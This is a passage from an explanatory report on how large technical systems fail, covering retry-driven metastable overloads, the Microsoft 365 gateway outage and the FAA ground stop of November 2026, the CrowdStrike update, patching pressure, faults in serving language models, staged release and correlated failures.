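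About 45% of the triggers in the public cases were engineers' errors or undetected bugs, and about 35% of the incidents involved a surge in load. Nearly half of the incidents had more than one trigger. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Outages most often lasted between four and ten hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. In December 2021, a planned expansion at AWS overloaded an internal network, and the resulting outage disrupted airlines and payment systems for several hours.

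These figures cover outages bad enough for a company to explain in public, so they give little indication of how often small metastable failures happen and end unnoticed. Many reports left out details, so Huang and colleagues had to judge whether a sustaining effect was present, and they mark several cases as only plausible. The AWS count is the most useful because it has a denominator, but 15 outages at one company is a small sample.

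The Twitter case is better documented and did not involve retries. Engineers were running a routine test at peak load on a busy day. Long queues filled the memory of a core service, so the garbage collector, which frees unused memory, had to work harder. That slowed the service and made the queues longer. This feedback reduced the system's capacity without increasing the number of requests. The success rate stopped falling only after engineers had cut the load several times.

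One case supports the safety condition. A cluster running the Apache Cassandra database at 10% to 30% of its capacity suffered a severe trigger and a large multiplication of work, but recovered by itself when the trigger ended.

### Predicting a failure before it happens

Explaining a metastable failure afterwards is easier than finding a vulnerable system in advance. A load test can show that one configuration fails under one pattern of traffic, but nobody can test every combination of queue length, timeout, retry policy and surge. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes searching with the fastest methods first. The team, most of them at AWS, start with a mathematical model that runs in seconds, check its predictions in a simulation that takes minutes, and then run an emulation on real cloud machines for several hours. They stress-test the real service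 only with the settings that look most likely to fail.

In one simulation, a server could handle 10 requests a second, and clients waited five seconds and retried up to five times. Traffic ran at its normal 5 requests a second for five minutes, rose to 15 for ten minutes, and then returned to 5 for half an hour. The service recovered when its queue had room for 35 requests, but with room for 150 it still had not recovered by the end.

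A shorter queue helps because clients stop waiting after 5 seconds. A server that handles 10 requests a second needs 15 seconds to work through a full queue of 150, so it spends its time on requests that clients have already abandoned. Each original request can lead to six attempts, so 5 new requests a second can become up to 30 arrivals a second. A full queue of 35 takes only 3.5 seconds to clear. The server then turns many requests away, but it usually answers the ones it accepts in time, and 10 useful answers a second are more than enough for 5 new requests a second.

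The mathematical model also put the tipping point, beyond which the service was likely to get stuck, at about 40 requests in the queue and 30 waiting to retry. An operator could set an alarm at such a threshold.

The emulation reproduced the failure, but the share of requests that were retries was 20% higher than in the simulation, and Isaacs and colleagues were still investigating why. By then they had simulated at most three interdependent services, far fewer than a large cloud contains. They say the modelling results have little practical value to operators until a test on the real system confirms them. Other researchers have tried to prove that a system will recover from any shocks an imagined adversary imposes.

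### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email service Exchange Online failed across the world, along with parts of Teams, SharePoint, Copilot and other Microsoft 365 services. The disruption lasted almost 24 hours. In the 60 hours after it began, people filed more than 7.7 million reports on the outage-tracking site Downdetector, according to *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure* (Kehoe, 2026). Some British hospitals rescheduled procedures, and New Zealand's immigration service paused visa processing.

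Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the outage to a latent defect in the gateway servers that handle connections to Exchange Online. The defect affected a configuration of Windows that ordinary Windows machines don't use. Three conditions together activated it: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved onto the Exchange Online gateway, and North American demand was at its daily peak. Microsoft says this combination was within normal operating limits and would have caused no disruption without the defect.

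The defect came from an update that Microsoft had begun installing in July to fix an earlier problem with the gateways. The update spread gradually around the world, as the company's safety procedure requires, and ran for more than three months without trouble, according to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage*. Under certain loads, however, it caused lock contention. A lock lets only one process at a time use a shared resource, and when too many processes need it, they have to wait. Connections then pile up and use the server's processors and memory until it stops responding.

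Microsoft had tested the gateways under load before the outage, but with different traffic and mostly on weaker machines. Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna, quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), said that the contention was worse on newer machines with more processor cores. More cores mean more processes competing for the same lock. Weaker machines were therefore less likely to expose this defect, although testers might reasonably expect them to be the harder test.

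About 15 hours before the main outage, a routing problem in the eastern United States caused Teams requests to time out. Software automatically moved Teams traffic to a second gateway, which Exchange Online also used. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* gives the time as 01:07 UTC. The move increased the load and changed the traffic pattern, and isolated servers began to fail in some regions.

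The change in traffic departed from the conditions Microsoft had tested. It resembles distribution shift in a machine-learning model, because the gateways had reliably handled the mixture of requests they had received since July, but that record was weak evidence of how they would handle a different mixture on fewer machines. Microsoft's operators had routinely moved traffic and taken servers out for maintenance, but the tests had not covered both together on the newest hardware with the July update installed.

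Nearly 14% of gateway capacity was unavailable when American demand peaked. Microsoft first blamed an unrelated issue the day before, but stated in its final report that the servers were out for planned work. As gateways stopped responding, traffic management sent their users to the remaining gateways, which then failed under the added traffic. This was a cascading failure, which spreads because the load or errors of a failed part fall on the parts still working.

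Some invented numbers show how little it takes. Suppose 100 servers can each handle 100 requests a second, and users send 7,500 in total.

| Event | Load per working server | Mean time in the system |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 servers work | 75 | 0.04 s |
| 14 go out of service | 87 | 0.08 s |
| Another service adds 800 requests a second | 97 | 0.29 s |
| 4 more servers fail | 101 | Grows without limit |

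After the last step, every remaining server is overloaded, and each further loss adds load to the others. At Microsoft, the defect could make a server stop responding at a load its hardware should have handled.

In less than two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers in North America were unresponsive. Traffic then moved to other regions and overloaded the gateways there. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* reports that Microsoft had divided the gateways into thousands of units that should have contained such a failure, but the isolation did not work because of "a separate issue".

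Engineers first saw high load on the surviving servers, which could have meant a surge in demand. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) and Information Age's account give clock times that show how long the diagnosis and repair took.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November, 16:20 | The main outage begins |
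| 19:20 | Engineers conclude that missing servers, and not extra demand, are causing the high load |
| 22:00 | Restarts and workarounds have failed to restore service |
| 13 November, 00:30 | Engineers find that competing processes are blocking connections |
| 07:20 | Engineers have reversed the July change on part of the capacity |
| 10:00 | Services begin to stabilise |
| 16:10 | The disruption for customers ends |
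| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

Returning servers to service did not help at first, because waiting traffic overwhelmed them and they stopped responding again. If a fifth of the servers are working and everyone is still trying to connect, each server receives about five times its usual traffic, plus the retries. Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026), which uses traffic data from the network-monitoring company Kentik, also attributes part of the delay to client retries. Those data show a shorter outage than Microsoft's own times do, almost 18 hours.

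The age of the defect caused further delay. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change work on recent updates, and this one was months old, so engineers had to build a new update that restored the earlier code. They then took each server out of service, restarted it, installed the update, restarted it again and put it back. According to iTnews, they eventually repaired many servers together, sometimes over half of those in a region. Returning servers in large blocks also spreads the waiting traffic across many of them.

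This may have been a metastable failure, since the overload showed the characteristic sign of outlasting some of its triggers. The North American peak had passed by the early hours of 13 November, and Teams recovered earlier than Exchange Online by moving to the other gateway. But the defect remained until engineers removed it, and new regions reached their morning peaks in the meantime. Nobody outside Microsoft can tell whether cutting the load would have restored service with the defect still there.

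Microsoft found no sign of a cyberattack in the Outlook outage, but the outage weakened its customers' defences against attacks. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *微软公布 Outlook 全球宕机最终报告* (2026), a feature that deletes malicious emails after delivery ran late because it could not get current threat information, so some users were exposed to those emails for longer than usual.

### Remedies and how they fail

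Load shedding reduces load directly by refusing some requests immediately so that the system can finish the others. Engineers used it in more than half of the incidents that Huang and colleagues studied, but the study found that they often don't know how much to shed. In the retry example, turning away 100 of the 700 original requests isn't enough if clients send each of the other 600 twice, because 1,200 requests still reach a service that can handle only 1,000.

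Refusing a request also takes computing work. If a refusal takes a tenth as much work as an answer, a server that can answer 100 requests a second can spend all its time on refusals when 1,000 arrive each second. Operators also have to decide in advance which requests matter most, because software that refuses requests at random is as likely to drop a hospital's drug order as its canteen menu.

A limit on retries weakens the feedback loop by reducing the extra work a failure can create. If each request can be retried only once, retries can at most double the load. But the limit has to apply to the whole chain of programs. If three programs in a chain leading to a database each make up to three attempts, one click can produce 27 attempts at the database. People who press "refresh" add retries that no program controls. Even in normal operation, a strict limit exposes users to brief errors that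 a second attempt would have hidden.

Randomised backoff spreads out retries by making each client wait for a partly random time, which usually increases after each failure. If a brief fault causes 700 requests to fail at once and every client retries exactly one second later, all 700 arrive together. If each client instead picks a random delay of up to ten seconds, about 70 arrive per second, which a service with spare capacity for 300 requests per second can handle.

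Backoff helps much less when the overload lasts. If 700 requests fail every second and each client retries once after an average of five seconds, 700 retries soon arrive every second, just as they would without the delay. Longer delays give engineers time to respond or the trigger time to pass, but only fewer retries or more capacity can end a lasting overload.

A circuit breaker is code in the calling program that stops sending requests when too many have failed. After a pause it sends a few test requests, and resumes normal traffic if they succeed. The pause reduces the load on the failing service so that it can clear its queue. A badly chosen threshold can turn a small failure into a complete one. If one of a database's ten sections fails, a breaker that trips at 5% errors blocks the nine healthy sections as well. Breakers that resume traffic at the same moment can cause a new surge, so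 they too need random delays.

An operator can limit how far an overload spreads by partitioning the servers into separate pools and preventing traffic from moving between them. But the pools then can't share spare capacity. By the queue formula, one pool with a capacity of 100 and a load of 90 has a mean delay of 0.1 seconds. If the same machines are split into ten pools, each with a capacity of 10 and a load of 9, the mean delay rises to 1 second. One pool may also overload while others have spare capacity.

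Partitions have to be separate in practice as well as on the plan. Microsoft had units, regions and two different gateway systems, but automatic rerouting carried load across all of these boundaries. Rerouting usually helps, because failures of a few servers are much more common than failures of the whole fleet. It does harm when the remaining servers have too little spare capacity or share the defect that broke the first ones.

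Adding capacity raises the load at which a system can recover, and several operators in Huang and colleagues' sample did this. But new machines take time to start, and Microsoft found that waiting traffic can overwhelm them as they come online. It is safer to restrict traffic first and let it back gradually.

Microsoft's repair plan addresses several of these links. IT之家 reports that the company intends to keep a Teams failover within the affected region by the end of 2026, and to divide gateway capacity by service in early 2027 so that Teams traffic can't use up what Exchange Online needs. It also plans to run load tests on its newest machines with more realistic traffic and find ways to protect returning servers from a second overload. According to internal memos that IBTimes UK describes, the plan also includes load shedding and a target of resolving future incidents within an hour. These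 are sensible responses to this outage, but they may not prevent a different one if the new tests miss combinations of conditions that have not yet caused trouble.

### Services that run large language models

Public evidence about overload in language-model services is limited. Isaacs and colleagues cite an OpenAI outage that affected ChatGPT, the video service Sora and the company's API as a widely reported example of a metastable failure. They do not analyse the outage, so it confirms that such services can fail in this way but does not show which feedback loop was responsible.

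There are reasons to expect language models to be hard to protect. One request may need a single word in reply and the next a long program, and the server can't tell in advance how much work an answer will take. Queueing theory allows for this. If c is the standard deviation of the time per request divided by its mean, and ρ is the share of capacity in use (λ/μ), the mean time in a single queue becomes

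W = (1/μ) · [1 + (ρ / (1 − ρ)) · (1 + c²) / 2]

With c = 1, this is the same as the earlier formula and gives a delay of 0.1 seconds at 90 arrivals and a capacity of 100. With c = 2, the delay rises to 0.235 seconds, although the average request requires no more work. The formula is only a rough guide to language-model servers, because they process many requests together. But uneven work makes queues longer in most designs.

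An abandoned request to a language model can also waste more computation than one to an ordinary website. The server may have produced most of a long answer when the client disconnects, and a retry usually starts again from the first word. Programs that call a model many times to finish one task can multiply this waste if they repeat the whole task after one failed call. Operators can reduce the waste by stopping work as soon as a client disconnects and by limiting the length of answers under heavy load.

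A language-model service can also go down while its models are working normally. Microsoft lists Copilot among the services disrupted on 12 November, but the defect was in gateway servers that don't run language models.

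## System changes: updates, patches and configuration errors

An update that Microsoft had written to fix an earlier problem introduced the defect behind the Microsoft 365 outage. A change-induced failure is a non-adversarial failure that would not have happened without a change to the system's code, settings, data, model or physical equipment. Mistakes made while carrying out the change also count.

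A minor change can do great damage by triggering an existing fault. On 18 November 2025, engineers at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of the world's websites, changed the access permissions on a database. A database query then returned extra entries, which roughly doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to detect automated traffic. News Ghana's *Cloudflare Software Bug Disrupts Major Websites Across Globe* reports that the file went to every machine in the network. The software on those machines had a fixed limit on the file's size and crashed when the file exceeded it. ChatGPT and X were among the services that failed.

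The failure also came and went, which made it hard to diagnose. According to Xakep's *Глобальный сбой Cloudflare произошел не из-за атаки, а из-за ошибки* (2025), the database produced a new file every five minutes, and the file was bad only if the query ran on a part of the database that already had the new permissions. Cloudflare's engineers at first mistook this pattern for an attack. They ended the outage by restoring an earlier file.

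### Why testing before release misses some defects

A test shows only how a changed system behaves under test conditions. Test equipment usually differs in some way from the equipment in live use, as it did at Microsoft, because few organisations can afford a second copy of everything they run. Testers also can't fully reproduce how people will use the system in the future.

Other defects appear only when several conditions coincide. A system with 20 settings that can each be on or off has 1,048,576 combinations, and a team testing one every minute would need two years to test them all. Testers can cover every pair of settings with around ten well-chosen tests, which gives them a good chance of finding a defect that needs two conditions, but they will often miss one that needs five.

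The number of machines matters as well. Suppose an update crashes one machine in 1,000. A test on 50 machines has only a 5% chance of producing a crash. If the company then sends the update to 8 million machines at once, about 8,000 of them crash. Releasing the update gradually would test it once more under real conditions while crashing only a few machines.

### The US air traffic stop of 13 November 2026

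The FAA's network carries radar data and radio conversations between thousands of sites, partly over copper lines. Many of these lines use time-division multiplexing (TDM), an older method that gives each signal a fixed time slot. The contractor L3Harris runs the network and is moving it to fibre-optic lines. At each site it installs a device, made by Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) subsidiary Juniper, that translates the old signals into the packets that modern networks use.

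On 21 October 2026, an L3Harris technician tried to install a device at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, and failed. L3Harris suspended the work. The technician returned on Friday 13 November and again had difficulty. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes the explanation that FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave a House subcommittee on 1 December. An undetected fault in the main fibre line kept the device from configuring itself properly. The technician "ultimately forced it through", and the resulting configuration sent a flood of messages over the backup line, which was still copper.

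The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* puts the start of the trouble at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. Older equipment was receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and became unstable, according to FAA figures reported by MeriTalk. An ordinary web server could handle that rate, only 200 to 250 a second, but parts of the FAA's network date from the 1980s. The instability reached 17 of the 22 high-altitude (en-route) centres and several of the facilities that guide aircraft near airports. Air traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m.

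Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators that the configuration had created a data loop, as ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports. A loop is especially harmful if its devices also copy each message to several neighbours. If each trip round the loop doubles the number of messages, ten trips turn one message into 1,024. Investigators have not published the exact path the messages took. Bedford compared the flood of messages to a denial-of-service attack from within, according to Jalopnik's *FAA Details Arkansas Network Problems That Ground Stopped An Entire Country*.

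The network stabilised after L3Harris blocked El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where workers had replaced equipment about three weeks earlier. Finding the source took hours. An FAA employee helped find it, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times.

The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations by airlines and other operators that day, 9,082 of them by major airlines. It cautions that the ground stop did not cause them all. Reuters put the total, including the following weekend, at more than 18,000 cancellations and 1.5 million affected passengers, according to Travel Noire (2026).

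#### Conflicting accounts of the cause

L3Harris says that two types of router were incompatible and that a recent switch from copper to fibre made the problem worse. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, notes that the company's statement does not mention El Dorado or Amarillo, or explain why the flood spread so far. L3Harris has asked the router's manufacturer, which it did not name, to modify its software.

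HPE says that it did not receive the request and that its device "performed exactly as it was configured and did not fail" (Burke, 2026, *L3Harris Technologies*). Its chief executive, Antonio Neri, disputes that the device is a router. He said in an interview that multicasting, a feature that sends one message to many recipients, was on although this site did not need it (Burke, 2026, *CEO Antonio Neri Says HPE Circuit To Packet Device Worked ‘As Configured’*). Jalopnik reports that the feature is on by default. If so, the installer failed to turn it off, and HPE shares some responsibility for choosing that default.

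Cisco made the older routers that the flood overwhelmed. In a post-mortem seen by the Wall Street Journal, Cisco says that L3Harris enabled a broadcasting feature at the edge of the network, when it belongs nearer the centre, and that the contractor prolonged the trouble by detecting it slowly. People familiar with the matter identified Cisco to the newspaper as the manufacturer that L3Harris had asked for a software change.

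The FAA blames a bad installation and a bad configuration, but Bedford told Congress that these had also exposed a design flaw. Neither the FAA nor L3Harris had noticed it until three elements coincided. Duffy called it "our vendor's error" but conceded that the FAA should have supervised its contractor better.

All of these accounts are consistent with a device that sent messages more widely than it should have and older routers that could not handle them. The parties disagree about the remedy, and so about who should pay for it. If L3Harris is right, the routers need new software, but if Cisco and Duffy are right, the two kinds of device work together when configured properly. Every party has an interest in the answer, including Duffy, who is asking Congress for $50 billion to modernise air traffic control.

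The FAA's root-cause analysis is still preliminary. On 2 December Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris's testing, installation and monitoring, and to audit the FAA's oversight, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. Duffy says L3Harris has not handed over the network logs for the day, but L3Harris says FAA officials have had access to them since 14 November.

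#### What the earlier installations could show

The FAA had good reason to consider the router installation routine. The agency had tested the router for a year, and 68 earlier installations had gone well, according to Engadget's *FAA suspends installation of router that led to a ground stop*. The technician had done similar work many times.

But 68 successes are weak evidence about a rare failure. If each installation had a 1% chance of going wrong, 68 in a row would still succeed about half the time. FedScoop reports that the programme is expected to convert more than 3,600 routers, and at that rate about 36 installations would fail. The calculation also assumes that the sites are alike, but El Dorado had a faulty fibre line and a copper backup. The failed attempt there in October was better evidence about El Dorado than the 68 successes elsewhere.

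The same network had failed in a similar way before. According to Hanson, a technician from the company that later became L3Harris misconfigured a router in November 2009, and the outage delayed 820 flights. An FAA report found that a system meant to warn engineers of overloaded routers had not worked. The 2023 ground stop also began during maintenance. The Hill's *FAA identifies contractor involved in outage that cause nationwide ground stop* reports that contractors deleted the files while synchronising the live database with its backup.

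Keeping the old equipment was also risky, because telephone companies are retiring TDM services and the FAA could lose circuits it has not yet moved, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Why does the FAA still rely on copper communications lines?* (2026). But the agency could choose safer hours for the work. It usually maintains major facilities at night but has done such work at remote sites by day, perhaps because it assumed that a remote site could not halt air traffic nationwide. The FAA says it will reconsider the timing. It has also turned off the broadcasting function on about 60 similar devices and paused new installations.

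### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells software called Falcon that watches computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 one of its updates crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but airlines, hospitals and banks depended on many of them. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to an update that called for 21 input values when Falcon's code supplied only 20.

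In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a new type of detection rule to Falcon. The definition of this type listed 21 fields for a rule to check, but the program that ran the rules supplied only 20 values. In the tests, and in the first rules the company released in March and April, the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches any value. The program therefore did not look up the missing value, and nothing went wrong.

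At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field. The company's automatic checker approved it because the checker was also written for 21 values. On customers' machines, Falcon tried to read the 21st value from a list of 20 and read memory past the end of the list. An ordinary program that does this usually crashes without affecting the rest of the computer, but Falcon runs inside the core of Windows, so the whole computer crashed, and many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

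CrowdStrike withdrew the rules after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received them, but a computer that crashes at startup may not run long enough to download a correction. Technicians had to start many machines in a special mode and delete the rules file by hand.

CrowdStrike released new versions of the Falcon program in stages, and customers could stay a version or two behind. But it sent rule files to everyone at once, to respond quickly to new attacks. It has since begun to release rules in stages too, given customers more control over them, and added a check that stops the program from reading past the end of the list.

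### The other outages of November 2026

Several other organisations lost services in the days after the Microsoft and FAA failures. Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages* is the main source for the causes below.

| Organisation | Stated cause | Function lost |
|---|---|---|
| Workday, 13–14 November | A disaster-recovery test unexpectedly connected to live databases | Access to personnel systems at several customers |
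| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | A software bug | Prompt processing of payments, with knock-on errors at other banks |
| United Airlines, 16 November | No root cause given; reports point to software for aircraft weight and balance | Departures on its main network |
| National Security Agency, 17 November | Scheduled routine maintenance | Part of its internal communications |
| Apple, 17 November | An internal update | iCloud sign-in, Apple Pay, Apple Music and the App Store |

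Workday itself shut customers out so that it could check its data, much as the FAA stopped flights for safety. The company was practising disaster recovery at the time, which complicates any recommendation for more rehearsals.

Three of the five stated causes were changes or tests that someone had started on purpose. The explanations from JPMorgan and United do not show whether a recent change was involved. None of the organisations in the table reported an attack. Elsewhere that week, however, someone inserted malicious code into a web tool from the company Optimizely, and a supplier of court websites in California took the sites offline after noticing suspicious activity.

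Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton told a House committee that nothing so far indicated a link between the outages, according to The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Several officials and security specialists think that the outages, even if unrelated, likely share a common background in a surge of software patches.

### The pressure to patch

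A patch is an update that repairs a flaw in software, often one that an attacker could use. AI systems now find such flaws quickly and cheaply, so software companies have many more to repair. Microsoft fixed about 1,400 security flaws in its October 2026 update, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days*. In November it fixed more than 1,200, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to figures from the security firm Qualys in The Business Times. Customers do not have 20 times as many updates to install, because each monthly update contains many fixes, but each update changes far more code.

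Delaying a patch leaves the flaw open to attackers, but installing it at once risks an outage. Suppose a break-in would cost a company $10 million and an outage would cost $1 million. Each day without the patch carries a 0.1% chance of a break-in. An untested patch has a 5% chance of causing an outage, and each day of testing halves that chance.

| Days of testing | Expected loss from attack | Expected loss from outage | Total |
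|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 1 | $10,000 | $25,000 | $35,000 |
| 2 | $20,000 | $12,500 | $32,500 |
| 3 | $30,000 | $6,250 | $36,250 |

The company should test for two days. If attackers learn to exploit the flaw and the daily chance rises to 1%, one day's delay costs $100,000 and the company should install the patch immediately.

Having many more patches to test has a similar effect, even if attackers get no faster. Suppose the same testers have four times as many patches to check, so they need four days to halve the risk of each. One day of testing now saves only about $8,000 in expected outages and still costs $10,000 in exposure. The company does best to skip the tests and accept a 5% chance of an outage. It will have more outages than before, even though nobody has been careless.

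Real decisions rarely come with such numbers. The most useful missing number is the probability that attackers will exploit a particular flaw. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026, of which 1,363 were known to have been exploited. An organisation that could predict which 1.4% would be exploited could take its time testing the other patches. The true share is higher, because the count includes only exploitation that someone noticed.

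Authorities sometimes recommend an outage. On 21 October 2026, researchers disclosed serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. AI systems had helped find the flaws. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency urged organisations to install the fixes or take vulnerable systems offline until they could. International Business Times UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?* reports that the emergency affected banks, airlines and Wikipedia, among others.

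A rushed defence caused an outage at Cloudflare on 5 December 2025, less than three weeks after the company's bot detector failed. Engineers were changing the network to block attacks exploiting React2Shell, a newly disclosed flaw in software for building websites. For about half an hour, some 28% of web requests returned an error, according to Root.cz's *Dnešní výpadek Cloudflare byl způsoben aktualizací kvůli React2Shell*.

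#### Did patching cause the November outages?

US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that companies' patching efforts were at times "creating short-term disruption". Yuval Itzchakov, co-founder of the security company A Security, argues that emergency patches go into core infrastructure within hours, often without full testing, and change components that everything else depends on. Anne Neuberger, a former White House deputy national security adviser, also expects patching on this scale to cause some failures. All three describe a plausible mechanism, and the arithmetic above supports it.

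The November outages are good evidence that system changes are dangerous, but their established causes do not yet show that AI-discovered flaws made those changes more so. The National Security Agency's outage is the only one that anyone has attributed to patching, and the unnamed source in Congress who did so called it ordinary patching. Microsoft's defect came from a repair to its gateways that had been running since the summer, so it was not an emergency fix. The FAA was replacing equipment because of its age, and Workday was running an exercise. Apple did not say what its internal update was for. A source at one large bank told Reuters that the bank was rushing to install patches, but JPMorgan has attributed its delays only to a software bug.

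### Changes to a model and to the software that runs it

A provider may replace a language model without telling the organisations that use it, and even an improvement can break a customer's program. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same programming problems. The share of answers that a computer could run directly fell from 52% to 10%. The June version tended to wrap its code in formatting marks, which look tidy in a chat window but stop a program that expects only code.

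Customers can often protect themselves from model changes by asking for a fixed version, which keeps the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, the same. But the software and hardware that use those weights to produce answers can still change. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three faults in these systems made its Claude models worse for some users in August and early September 2025.

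The earliest fault was a routing error that began on 5 August, when some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4, at first 0.8%, went to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer documents. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Because routing was "sticky", a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to have later ones go there too.

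On 25 August Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on some of its servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to words that should have been very unlikely, so an answer to a question in English might have Thai or Chinese characters in the middle. Engineers reversed the change on 2 September.

A separate change that began on 25 August was meant to improve how the software selects each next word, but it exposed a latent defect in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for Google's AI chips. The defect sometimes caused a fast method for finding the most probable words to return the wrong ones. Whether it appeared depended on unrelated details, such as whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. Anthropic eventually replaced the fast method with an exact one that was slightly slower.

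Anthropic had tested these changes with benchmarks and tried them on small groups of servers before wider release. The benchmarks did not detect the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had seen problems. The complaints looked inconsistent because the three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware. Anthropic has since made its tests more sensitive and begun running them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

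Most of these answers arrived on time and without an error message, like the wrong answers of a classifier under distribution shift, but here the cause was a change in the system rather than in the questions. A customer can look for such a change by asking the model the same test questions every day, but small tests detect only large effects. Suppose a company uses 200 questions and the model normally gets 180 right, with a typical daily variation of about 4. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, only one or two answers are affected, too few to stand out from the daily variation. If 16% do, and half of the affected answers are spoiled, the score falls by about 14 and the problem is obvious. Sticky routing makes the test less reliable, because the company's test may always reach a healthy server while some of its employees never do.

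Programs that call a model many times are more likely to get a bad answer. With 0.8% of requests affected independently, a task that needs 20 calls has a 15% chance of at least one bad answer.

### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, engineers install a change on a small share of machines, watch them, and extend it only if nothing goes wrong. Rollback means restoring the previous version. Together they limit the damage from a defect that causes visible problems immediately. If CrowdStrike had sent its July rules to 1% of its customers' machines and waited an hour, it would have seen the crashes and kept the rules off the other 99%.

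Staged release protects only the changes that go through it. Before Cloudflare's December 2025 outage, engineers were releasing the main change in stages. According to the company's post-mortem, they noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the change and turned the tool off. That second change went through a system that reaches the whole network within seconds. It triggered a coding error that had gone unnoticed for years because nobody had used that kind of off switch on that kind of rule before.

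A gradual change in one part of a system can also have sudden effects elsewhere. In November 2025, Cloudflare introduced the new database permissions gradually, but the file the database produced went out across its network all at once.

Staged release is weakest against defects that stay dormant. Suppose the conditions that activate a defect arise at random, once every 100 days on average. A ten-day release has about a 10% chance of encountering them. A 95% chance would require a 300-day release, and hardly any organisation can hold back an ordinary update for that long, let alone a security patch. Once a security patch is published, attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, so machines still waiting for the patch are in more danger than they were before it was published.

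The early stages of a rollout can also hide a defect that depends on load. While only 5% of servers have the change, the other 95% can take over from any that fail, so users notice nothing. Once every server has the change, no unchanged servers remain to take over.

Rollback works only if the machines can still receive the old version, and many of CrowdStrike's customers' computers could not. Engineers must also know which change to reverse. Soon after a release, it is reasonable to suspect the newest change. After four months, a system may have received hundreds of later changes, some of which rely on the faulty one, and rolling back the whole system would undo them all. Microsoft's July change was already too old for a simple rollback. If the faulty update was a security patch, reversing it also reopens the vulnerability it fixed.

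An operator can prepare for dormant defects by giving important changes their own off switch and testing the switch regularly. It can also keep some machines on an older version that has already been through a busy season. Maintaining both versions and fixing security flaws in each costs money, and most operators prefer to install the new version everywhere. Every machine then has the same defect and will meet the same conditions.

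## Correlated failure: when many systems need the same help at once

A correlated failure occurs when many systems fail at once from a shared cause, such as a common defect, like the one in Microsoft's gateways, or an outside event like a power cut. Organisations usually keep enough spare machines or standby staff for the ordinary number of failures, but a correlated failure can involve many times that number.

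Suppose ten hospitals each lose a diagnostic tool on 1% of days. If the losses are independent, the chance that all ten lose it on a given day is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If they all use one provider's model and its outages are the only cause, the chance is 1%, and it is lower if some outages are local. The average number of hospitals without the tool on a given day is 0.1 in every case, so the average doesn't show how likely they are to lose it together.

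A shared relief team would notice it. The table shows how often more hospitals would need help than the team could serve.

| Hospitals the team can help at once | Independent outages | One shared provider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 days a year | 3.7 days a year |
| 2 | One day in 24 years | 3.7 days a year |
| 9 | Practically never | 3.7 days a year |

Even a weak correlation matters when there are many systems. If n systems each fail with probability p, and r is the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the number that fail is

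n · p · (1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1) · r]

If 800 cars each have a 1% chance of needing help in a given minute, an average of 8 will need it. With no correlation between cars (r = 0), the standard deviation is 2.8, so enough staff for 16 cars, about three standard deviations above the average, would cover almost every minute. With r = 0.05, the standard deviation is 18, and the same margin requires enough staff for 62 cars.

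### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The driverless-taxi company Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. At some junctions, a car first asked a remote human assistant to confirm that it could go. According to Waymo's filing to California's regulator (Waymo, 2026), the cars then waited for an answer, which usually came promptly.

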